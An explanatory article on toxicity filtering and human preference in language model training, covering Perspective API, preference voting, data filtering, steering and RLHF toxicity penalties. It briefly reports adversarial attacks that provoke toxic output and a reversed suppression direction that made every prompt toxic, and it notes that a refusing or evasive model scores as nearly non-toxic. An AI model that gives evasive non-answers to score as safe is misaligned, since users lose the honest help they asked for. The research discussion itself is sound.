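# Toxicity filtering and human preference in language model training

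## What is toxicity filtering, and how is human preference measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from large collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, and a model that has learned from it can produce abuse. Developers try to prevent this by removing abusive text from the training data, penalizing abusive outputs during training, and checking finished responses before the user sees them. "Toxicity filtering" is an umbrella term for all three methods.

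The same developers also train their chatbots to give responses that people prefer. This aim overlaps with reducing toxicity, since most users presumably do not want a chatbot to insult them, but researchers measure the two differently. They usually measure toxicity with a classifier, a model that scores text automatically, and preference with votes, ratings or records of how users behave.

### What a toxicity classifier measures

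Researchers have mostly used "toxicity" to mean whatever Perspective API scores highly. Perspective is a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make somebody leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity.

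Software cannot apply that definition directly, so people label a large number of comments, and a model learns from the labels to give new text a score between 0 and 1. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, describes this score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the labelling instructions required only one of the two. The classifier receives a short text without the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, so it gives an insult between friends the same score as the same insult between strangers.

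Learning from similarity can also lead a classifier to treat harmless words as toxic because they often appear in toxic comments. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* gives an early example. Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, and 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman".

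Rudeness is also only one of several things that can be wrong with a response. Suppose a user shares a plan for a café and asks a chatbot for an honest opinion. The reply "Only a fool would open a café on these numbers" uses toxic wording. "Your rent is higher than the income you forecast, so you will lose money every month" is a harsh judgement, but an accurate one if the arithmetic holds. A warm, helpful explanation of how to hide cash sales from the tax office contains harmful information but no rude words. "I'm sorry, I can't advise on business decisions" is a refusal.

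A toxicity classifier is meant to catch insults like the remark about the fool. The tax advice contains little for it to detect and the refusal contains nothing, so a model that refused every request would get a nearly perfect toxicity score. The judgement about the rent is harder to classify because insults and honest reviews share many words ("hopeless", "terrible", "a waste of money"). A single sentence can also contain both an insult and a fair criticism, as in "Only a fool would sign this lease, because the rent is higher than your income." An ideal filter would remove the insult and keep the point about the rent.

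### One prompt, three filters

Developers filter training data long before anyone types the question about the café. They score web pages for toxicity and drop those above some threshold. Suppose the pages include a forum where a retired restaurant owner criticizes strangers' business plans, rudely but mostly correctly. If the filter drops the forum, the model learns neither his insults nor his reasoning about rent. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have filtered training text with Perspective. This service flags African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content too readily, so filtering with it removes a disproportionate amount of both.

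The developer applies a toxicity penalty later in training, when the model can already answer questions and the developer is adjusting how it answers them. The model writes several responses to prompts like the one about the café, and a reward model, itself trained on people's choices between responses, scores each one. The developer then subtracts a penalty for toxicity from the score. If the sentence about the fool and the one about the rent are equally useful to users, the penalty leaves the one about the rent with the higher score, and training makes responses like it more frequent.

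An output filter acts on the finished response without changing the model. The model writes its answer, a classifier scores it, and if the score is too high the system blocks the answer, rewrites it or replaces it with a stock apology. The user then sees what looks like a refusal, although the model did answer. Filtering can also vary with how a person accesses the model. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested sensitive statements on Gemini and ChatGPT and found systematic differences in moderation between the web page and the programming interface of what is ostensibly the same model. A user who complains that "the model" is prudish may therefore be objecting to a separate filter.

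### Toxicity over repeated samples

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one response per prompt reveals little. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They draw k responses to each prompt, score all of them, and compute two numbers:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest score among the k responses to each prompt, then average those maxima over all prompts.
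- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the k responses scores 0.5 or more.

Here are invented scores for three prompts with k = 4.

| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Highest | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café plan | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| Bread recipe | 0.03, 0.04, 0.12, 0.07 | 0.12 | no |
| Football rivalry | 0.20, 0.55, 0.91, 0.30 | 0.91 | yes |

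The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.12 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.55, and the toxicity probability is 2/3, or about 0.67. Both depend only on the most toxic response to each prompt. The average of all twelve scores, which *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) also reports, is only 0.26, and nine of the twelve responses fall below the threshold.

Both numbers also depend on k. With only the first two responses to each prompt, the expected maximum falls to 0.23 and the probability to 1/3, although the model has not changed. *Aya Model* (2024) also warns that more samples produce higher figures, so results with k = 25 are not directly comparable to results with k = 10.

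Gehman and colleagues used 25 continuations per prompt. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had five language models of the time continue the first halves. None of these models had been trained as a chatbot. On prompts that were not themselves toxic, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50; on toxic prompts the figures were 0.75 and 0.87. A model that produced a toxic continuation 2.7% of the time, independently and on every prompt, would have a toxicity probability of 0.50 over 25 tries. Real prompts vary, so the true average rate would be somewhat higher. The researchers also tested early remedies on GPT-2. Further training on non-toxic text cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23, while a list of banned words cut it to 0.43.

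These results are dated, and Perspective's scores have since changed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Nobody will be able to repeat this check after 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

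The threshold of 0.5 is also less reliable than it looks. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real collection of text. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, the same evidence implies a chance of about 4.5% in a collection where only 2 comments in 100 are toxic.

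### How far classifiers disagree

Perspective's quirks would matter less if every classifier measured the same thing. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether classifiers do so for hate speech, the part of toxicity that disparages people for characteristics such as race or religion. They built more than 1.3 million English sentences from templates, most of them hostile statements about one of 125 groups and the rest positive or neutral. They ran these through seven systems: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models instructed to detect hate speech.

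The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems agreed most on sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender, and least on sentences about education, class and interest groups.

Some of this gap surely arises because the seven companies' scores are not necessarily on the same scale. Fasching and Lelkes found that OpenAI's service begins to flag text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. But the services still disagree after accounting for these thresholds. Positive sentences about white nationalists averaged above 0.99 on Mistral's service and 0.02 on OpenAI's, so Mistral's would flag them and OpenAI's would not. Mistral's service apparently reacts to the group mentioned, and OpenAI's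 to what the sentence says about that group. Either policy is defensible, and a developer who chooses one of these services also adopts its policy.

The study is limited because its template sentences are cruder than real abuse, its systems date from 2024, and it has no human judgments to check the systems against. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that a comparison with human perceptions is under way, but people also disagree with each other, as Kumar, Kelley and colleagues' *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found in a survey of 17,280 participants. Still, it seems that "our method halved toxicity" means the method halved one classifier's score, and that if the developer also used that classifier to filter the data, the evaluation cannot detect what the filter got wrong.

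### Votes between two responses

The standard way to measure human preference is to show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to grade by the same rubric.

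The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people pick a given response. It depends on how ties are counted, and ties are common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that 20.4% of nearly 1.4 million Arena votes were ties. If 100 people compare a filtered response with an unfiltered one, and 45 choose the filtered response, 35 choose the unfiltered one and 20 call a tie, the filtered response's win rate is 45%. It rises to 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and to 56% if ties are dropped. Some authors instead report the difference between wins and losses, which here is +10.

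To rank many models at once, Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each model gets a strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Strengths add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody ever compared them. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, with a strength for each response in place of one for each model.

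The formula can't represent groups of voters with different preferences. If half the voters want blunt criticism and the other half want gentleness, a blunt model and a gentle one get equal scores, just as they would if nobody had a preference. The plain form of the formula can't represent ties either. The usual fix is to count a tie as half a win for each model, but this treats a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two useless ones.

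### Ratings, and whether the user stays

A rating scale can tell those cases apart because each response gets its own mark, but the meaning of the marks drifts over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes, an absolute verdict much like a low rating, averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose when they followed the same voter over time. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. So comparisons hold steady, but they don't show whether the winning response was any good.

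Data on user behaviour takes no extra effort to collect. If a user continues the conversation, the last response may have been good. Perspective similarly defines toxic comments as ones expected to make people leave. The evidence that they do is mixed at best. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested the idea on a chatbot. They trained a classifier on 3.1 million messages by Meta's BlenderBot to predict whether the user would reply, then used it to choose the best of 20 candidate responses. Crowdworkers liked the chosen responses no better than the original chatbot's (a difference of −1 point between wins and losses). The share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly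 ones from 9% to 12.5%, as people also reply to provocation. Selecting instead for responses likely to draw joyful replies of at least five words gained 9.5 points and halved the controversial share. The largest gain, 12 points, came from selecting for user replies of at least 20 words, but those responses were also unfriendly 12.5% of the time. Results from an older, small chatbot are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that friendliness, engagement and preference do not always increase together.

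### People without a vote

All of these methods collect the user's opinion during the conversation, long before the user sees the results of following the advice. For example, a café owner who prefers flattery to a calculation of whether they can afford the rent will vote for the flattering response, even if the lease later causes problems.

A bigger gap is harm to other people, which affects the result only if the voter happens to care about it. The owner may well prefer the friendly advice on hiding cash sales, but following it harms other taxpayers and the honest café across the street, who have no vote. Nor does the neighbour in a cruel joke that the user asked for and enjoyed. Chiang and colleagues handled unsafe content separately from the vote, with a moderation classifier that flagged about 3% of requests. A high win rate for an unfiltered response therefore shows that users liked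 it, but not whether the filter would have protected someone else.

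## What does removing toxic text from the training data do to a model's responses?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it practises predicting the next word in billions of sentences. A developer who wants a less toxic chatbot can start by removing toxic text from this data. The model then produces fewer insults, but it may also answer fewer questions correctly and get worse at recognizing insults. One experiment suggests that the model also becomes harder to detoxify later.

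Researchers have measured these effects with classifiers and standard tests of ability. People did not compare a filtered model's responses with an unfiltered model's in any of the training experiments described here, so any conclusions about user preference drawn from these experiments are inferences. Crowdworkers have rated detoxified models in other studies.

### Dropping, down-weighting and rewriting

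In ordinary pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the text before it, and training adjusts the model to make the actual tokens more probable. It tries to maximize a sum over all tokens in the data:

Σ w · log P(token | preceding text)

The weight w is normally 1 for every token. Most data filtering changes either the weights or the text.

Document filtering removes every page that scores above the toxicity threshold by setting the page's training weight, w, to 0. Suppose one of these pages includes a retired restaurant owner's post, "Only a fool would sign this lease, because the rent is higher than your income". The model then isn't trained on the insult, the reason that follows it, or anyone else's posts on the page.

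Down-weighting reduces a sentence's weight in the training loss, w, without removing the sentence. One version sets w = e^(−t/β), where t is the sentence's toxicity score and β controls how steeply the weight falls. With β = 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.9 gets a weight of 0.17 and one that scores 0.05 gets 0.90, so the model still learns from the more toxic sentence, but about a fifth as much as from the other. A harsher version makes w negative for selected tokens, which trains the model to make them less likely. If the weights apply to single tokens, the developer can penalize "fool" without changing the weight of the rest of the sentence.

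Rewriting keeps w at 1 and changes the words. A second language model turns the post into "Don't sign this lease, because the rent is higher than your income." This is the most attractive option for anyone who wants honest criticism without abuse, provided the rewriting model can distinguish criticism from abuse. But it takes a lot of compute, since a language model has to process every toxic passage.

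A fourth method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each training sentence, depending on the classifier's score, and leaves the weights and the words unchanged. When the model is in use, the developer starts every response with the "good" marker. The model still learns from the owner's posts, but it also learns to associate his style with the "bad" marker.

### What developers filter, and who disappears

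It's hard to find out which of these methods commercial developers use. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering they describe into eight strategies, including banned words, blocked websites, toxicity classifiers and "quality" classifiers that keep pages resembling Wikipedia or other trusted text. Some reports, including those on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no strategy, and others are vague. Stranisci and Hardmeier see a trend towards disclosing less, as developers have shifted their attention to the later stages of training.

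They also tested seven filters on samples of about 100,000 English web pages each. They located the names of people in these pages, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. The banned-word list behind C4, a widely used public collection of web pages, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from post-colonial countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The toxicity classifiers also removed mentions of women more often, but they removed less than 1% of the mentions of every group. With Perspective at a threshold of 0.8, the gap was negligible (0.13% for Western women, 0.11% for Western men).

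So the bias runs in a consistent direction but is mostly small. Pornography explains some of it, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor. The study counts the people a text mentions, so it can't show whether filters remove what women write. The known problem with African-American English, by contrast, concerns who wrote the text.

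The choice of filter matters more than these percentages suggest, because different filters remove different sentences. A second classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the first had flagged. Quality classifiers can't replace these filters. One quality classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the text it kept was more toxic on average than the original.

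### The cost of a stricter threshold

That result fits an earlier experiment. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on differently filtered data. To filter for toxicity, they scored the pages of C4 with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. They then tested the models on question-answering datasets from several domains. Toxicity filtering made the models less toxic but worse at answering questions, and quality filtering had the opposite effects.

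| Pages removed | Data kept | Change in average question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic pages) | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on data heavily filtered for toxicity generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. On every identification test, the best model had been trained on data with the *least* toxic pages removed. This matters for a chatbot that has to moderate a forum or explain to a user why a message hurt somebody.

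Longpre and colleagues concede that the question-answering losses may come from having less data. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because in their own results a quality filter that kept 84% of the data raised performance by 1.0%, while the toxicity filter that kept 86% lowered it by 1.2%. A fairer check would remove as many pages at random as the toxicity filter removed.

Toxicity filtering may affect a model's responses partly because it removes some well-written text. In the Pile, another public collection the researchers analysed, books had the most toxic content of any source but were also among the highest in quality, since novels contain swearing and sex as well as good prose. Pages with high toxicity scores were also much longer than average. Removing every page above a toxicity threshold can therefore discard a long, well-written text because of a few scenes.

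The losses are modest, and a user might never notice a 2.7% drop. Still, other researchers took them as a sign that toxic text should stay in the data in some form. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to keep it. For toxicity, the "human preferences" in the title are scores from Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on people's labels of online comments, rather than preferences that people expressed in the study.

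The models were very small, with 124 million parameters. Conditional training worked best. It cut the average toxicity score of 4,096 unprompted texts from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model was slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Document filtering reduced toxicity the second most. Down-weighting with the exponential formula barely reduced toxicity and made the model considerably less capable. Korbak and colleagues also found that the markers used in conditional training worked much better when present from the start than when added only for the last half or tenth of training. However, the researchers used the same classifier to assign the markers and to score the results.

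### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data. They argue that the data should be judged by how toxic the model is after the developer has finished adjusting it, because hardly anyone uses a model straight after pretraining.

The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mix, using different random seeds. A moderate amount of 4chan slightly improved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the models got steadily better at detecting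 toxicity as the 4chan share rose.

The researchers then detoxified the models by steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it writes:

1. Feed the model texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and record the activity of each attention head, a small component of the network.
2. For each head, fit a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the label from that activity. The probe gives a direction that corresponds to toxicity.
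3. Pick the 30 heads whose probes are most accurate.
4. While the model generates text, shift the activity of those heads away from toxicity, by a weak, medium or strong amount.

Perspective scored the outputs for 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from Toxigen, a set of statements about demographic groups. Scores here run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means the model predicts words less well.

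| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
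| With 10% 4chan | strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model. When both are steered with the same strength, it is less toxic in every comparison. Li and colleagues' claim that even weak steering of the 4chan model beats all the alternatives they tried is true on Toxigen but not on RealToxicityPrompts. There, the 4chan model with weak steering scores 20.09, while the clean model with strong steering scores a less toxic 13.33.

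It's fairer to compare rows with a similar loss. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model scores much better on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33), so its advantage is limited to Toxigen, at least at that strength. The lowest scores in the table also come with a higher loss, 3.23 instead of 2.60. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 25 equally likely next tokens instead of 13.

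The paper's results on further training may matter more than those on steering, because commercial developers rely more on further training. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the clean model scored 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 13.02, with almost the same loss. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, the 4chan data helped only slightly (28.00 against 25.78).

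### Is a clearer idea of toxicity easier to suppress?

The proposed explanation is geometric. A network must represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept. They measure overlap as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same line).

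Suppose, for illustration, that the directions for "insulting" and "blunt" have a cosine of 0.8. Moving the model one unit away from insults then also moves it 0.8 units away from bluntness, so it may stop giving its honest verdict on the café's rent as well. With a cosine of 0.2, it would move only 0.2 units away from bluntness. The hypothesis is that seeing many insults in training, rather than few, lets a model represent them with their own direction instead of one that overlaps with other concepts.

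A toy experiment supports the first step. The researchers trained networks with four dimensions to represent twelve artificial patterns, some of them rare. The rare patterns were more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as they became more common.

The evidence from Olmo-1B is weaker. Probes detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, with an average gain of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). But a probe's accuracy measures how well toxicity can be read from the model's activations, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with those for other traits, such as bluntness. Steering also worked best with 10% 4chan data. At higher shares, toxicity after steering rose again, even though detection kept improving. If steering depended only on how clearly the model represents toxicity, the 25% model should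 have been the easiest to steer.

The 4chan models also saw more text in total, and much of it was informal conversation, which C4 may lack. The experiment did not include a model trained with the same amount of polite forum posts instead, which would show whether the toxicity itself helped. The steering result is interesting and the mechanism is plausible, but one small model and two seeds can't settle what a developer should do with a model hundreds of times larger.

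### The case for cleaning at the source

The opposing argument is that a developer can't rely on suppressing what a model has already learned, since users may find ways to bring it back. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, try to stop the model from learning toxic behaviour at all by penalizing specific tokens in the training data. They find those tokens with influence functions, which estimate how much a piece of training data changes the probability of a given output, without retraining the model. Simply deleting the most influential documents didn't work well: removing half the data cut toxicity by only about a third, and made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Their improved method has five steps:

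1. Collect examples of toxic and non-toxic continuations, sorted by Detoxify.
2. Estimate how much each training token makes the toxic continuations more probable, and subtract its effect on the non-toxic ones. The subtraction removes words like "the", which help with everything.
3. Rank documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high those tokens score.
4. Working down the ranking, select the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours until they make up 2% of the data.
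5. Train with w = −1 for the selected tokens and w = 1 for the rest.

The table below shows results on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt, for Pythia-1B, another open model with about a billion parameters. The final column is the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.591 | 50.9% |
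| Banned words | 0.448 | 49.8% |
| Document filtering with Detoxify | 0.357 | 49.1% |
| DPO after ordinary pretraining | 0.433 | 54.4% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 46.4% |

Coalson and colleagues' document filter removed all documents with a toxicity score above 0.25. They replaced them with clean text, so a shortage of data can't explain the small drop in accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that toxic pages contain useful material. IF-Guide reduces toxicity far more than the document filter does, but it also lowers accuracy more. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers applied IF-Guide as extra training to an existing model.

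IF-Guide used Detoxify both to select the toxic examples and to score the outputs, which biases the scores in the method's favor. With a different classifier that detects implied insults and stereotypes, IF-Guide reduced the toxicity probability from 0.563 to 0.230. That was still the best result in the comparison, but a much smaller reduction than with Detoxify.

Coalson and colleagues report that their model doesn't represent toxicity internally. At no layer did it give toxic words an average probability above 0.004, whereas the model after DPO still favoured them until the last few layers. That seems to contradict Li and colleagues, in whose view controlling toxicity depends on representing it well. But in another of the IF-Guide experiments, the researchers found a direction in the model's final layer that suppresses toxicity, and when they reversed it, every prompt led to toxic output.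 That presumably wouldn't happen if the model had no representation of toxicity. Perhaps both methods work by giving the model a clear representation of what to avoid.

Both groups also report that their models resist attacks better. An algorithm that searched for strings of text that provoke bad outputs succeeded 22% of the time against the IF-Guide model and about 40% against the ordinary and DPO models. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks on strongly steered models succeeded 38.5% of the time when the training data included 4chan and 46% when it didn't. That difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance.

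### Rewriting, and the loss of tone

Penalizing tokens teaches the model what not to write, but gives it no polite alternative. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, supply one by rewriting the text, in a procedure called HSPD. A language model receives a toxic passage and an instruction to rewrite it without the toxicity. A second, smaller model, trained on hate speech, processes the same text alongside it. Wherever the hateful model favours a word more strongly than the rewriting model does, the procedure makes that word less likely. It produces several versions this way and scores each one:

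score = λ · (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) · similarity to the original

With λ = 0.5, as in the main experiment, a version with toxicity 0.05 and similarity 0.70 scores 0.825, and one with toxicity 0.20 and similarity 0.90 scores 0.85. The procedure chooses the second, so it accepts a little more toxicity if the text stays closer to the original.

Toxicity probability on GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 0.54 without treatment to 0.18. The headline reduction, from 0.42 to 0.18, is smaller because it compares the result with the best rival methods. The instruction to rewrite lowered the score only to 0.48 by itself, and most of the improvement came from suppressing the hateful model's words. Shao and colleagues found similar reductions on three models of about 7 billion parameters.

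These were all existing models, though, trained further on rewritten hate speech rather than pretrained on cleaned data. The experiment therefore shows that the rewritten text can detoxify a model, but not what would happen if a developer rewrote an entire training collection. MMLU accuracy for GPT2-XL fell only from 31.8% to 30.8%, but guessing gives 25%, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

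The outputs also became more monotonous, with the variety of two-word phrases falling by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make text conservative or template-like and can weaken its tone, including sarcasm and emotional intensity. They also say that they relied mainly on automatic measures and did not run a systematic human evaluation.

Those losses could easily matter to users. Someone who asks for a frank opinion on a café plan may want some of the restaurant owner's exasperation, because it conveys how bad the lease is. "The rent may present a challenge" has a similar meaning without the insult, but it would leave the reader less worried than they should be. Another user may prefer the gentler version and still understand how serious the problem is. We can't use a similarity score to determine which of these users is the better judge of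 the response.

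## How is toxicity penalised during training, and when does the penalty work against preference?

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot on people's choices between responses, and at this stage they can lower the reward for toxic responses. Whether users like the result depends on the size of the penalty and what the model writes instead. A penalty can teach a model to criticise without insulting, but it can also teach it to avoid criticism altogether.

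### Training on preferences, step by step

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model imitates example answers until it responds to requests instead of merely continuing text.
2. It writes several responses to each of many prompts, and people choose between them.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices.
4. The chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

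In step 3, the reward model gives each response a score R. Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.9, the reward model gave the actual choice a 75% probability, and the loss is 0.29. With the scores the other way round, the loss would be 1.39 and training would change the reward model more.

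In step 4, the developer maximizes the average of R minus β · KL. The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much this movement costs. Without this term, the chatbot could drift into odd text that happens to score well. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(R/β)

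A response that the starting model almost never writes therefore begins with a large disadvantage. In practice the disadvantage is even larger, because the chatbot learns only from responses it writes during training. If it never writes a certain kind of answer, it can't learn that people would have liked it.

### Subtracting toxicity from the score

The simplest toxicity penalty replaces R in step 4 with

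R − λ · T

where T is the toxicity score and λ sets how much preference the developer will give up for less toxicity. Suppose a user asks whether to sign a lease for a café, and the model can write three responses. The scores are invented.

| Response | Preference R | Toxicity T |
|---|---|---|
| A, blunt and accurate: "Only a fool would sign this lease, because the rent is higher than your income." | 2.0 | 0.6 |
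| B, civil and accurate: "Don't sign this lease, because the rent is higher than your income." | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| C, civil and evasive: "Every lease has pros and cons, and only you can decide what is right for you." | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The next table shows the scores after the deduction.

| λ | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.90 | A |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 0.88 | B |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.86 | B |
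| 12 | −5.20 | 0.60 | 0.66 | C |

B scores higher than A when λ exceeds 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and C scores higher than B only when λ exceeds 0.9 / 0.08 = 11.25. Between these values, the penalty removes the insult and keeps the advice. This lowers preference only slightly, since 45% of people would pick B over A.

Suppose the model never writes B, perhaps because most of the frank criticism it has read was also rude. That leaves A and C, and C scores higher when λ exceeds 1.1 / 0.58, or about 1.9. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would pick C over A only 25% of the time. A developer who sets λ = 2 therefore gets the popular B from a model that sometimes writes it, but the unpopular C from a model that never does.

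So whether a penalty works against preference depends on which alternatives the model can produce, as well as on the size of λ. If a model becomes evasive, a developer could lower λ, or add examples of civil criticism in step 1 so that the model can produce responses like B.

The right λ is also hard to find in advance. Only differences between preference scores are meaningful, and their size varies between reward models, so λ = 2 may be a mild penalty with one reward model and a severe penalty with another.

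### A limit that adjusts its own penalty

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the penalty multiplier λ during training. The developer sets a limit on average harm, and λ rises or falls until the model meets that limit.

They limit harmfulness, which is a wider category than toxicity. Their crowdworkers checked each response against 14 kinds of harm, so even a polite answer could fail. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran Perspective on a later dataset from the same project, and it caught only 11% of the answers that annotators had labelled unsafe. Results about harm penalties are therefore only indirect evidence about penalties on rude wording.

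Safe RLHF uses two scoring models. The reward model learns from choices of the more helpful response, and the cost model learns from choices of the more harmful one. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so that safe responses get a cost below zero and unsafe ones a cost above zero. These labels are necessary because comparisons alone reveal which of two responses is worse but not whether either is acceptable. Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the combined score in a compact form:

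R − λ · (C − d)

Here C is the cost. λ increases when the average cost is above d, which penalises harmful responses more heavily, and decreases when the average is below d, which gives helpfulness more weight.

In the café example, suppose the limit on average toxicity is 0.2. At first the model mostly writes A, so average toxicity is near 0.6 and λ rises. Once λ passes 0.4, B scores higher than A and the model shifts towards B. If average toxicity then drops below 0.2, λ falls, and A scores higher again once λ is below 0.4. Ignoring the KL term, the process balances at λ = 0.4, with about 20% of responses like A and 80% like B. If the model can't write B, λ must rise to about 1.9, and the balance is 31% A and 69% C.

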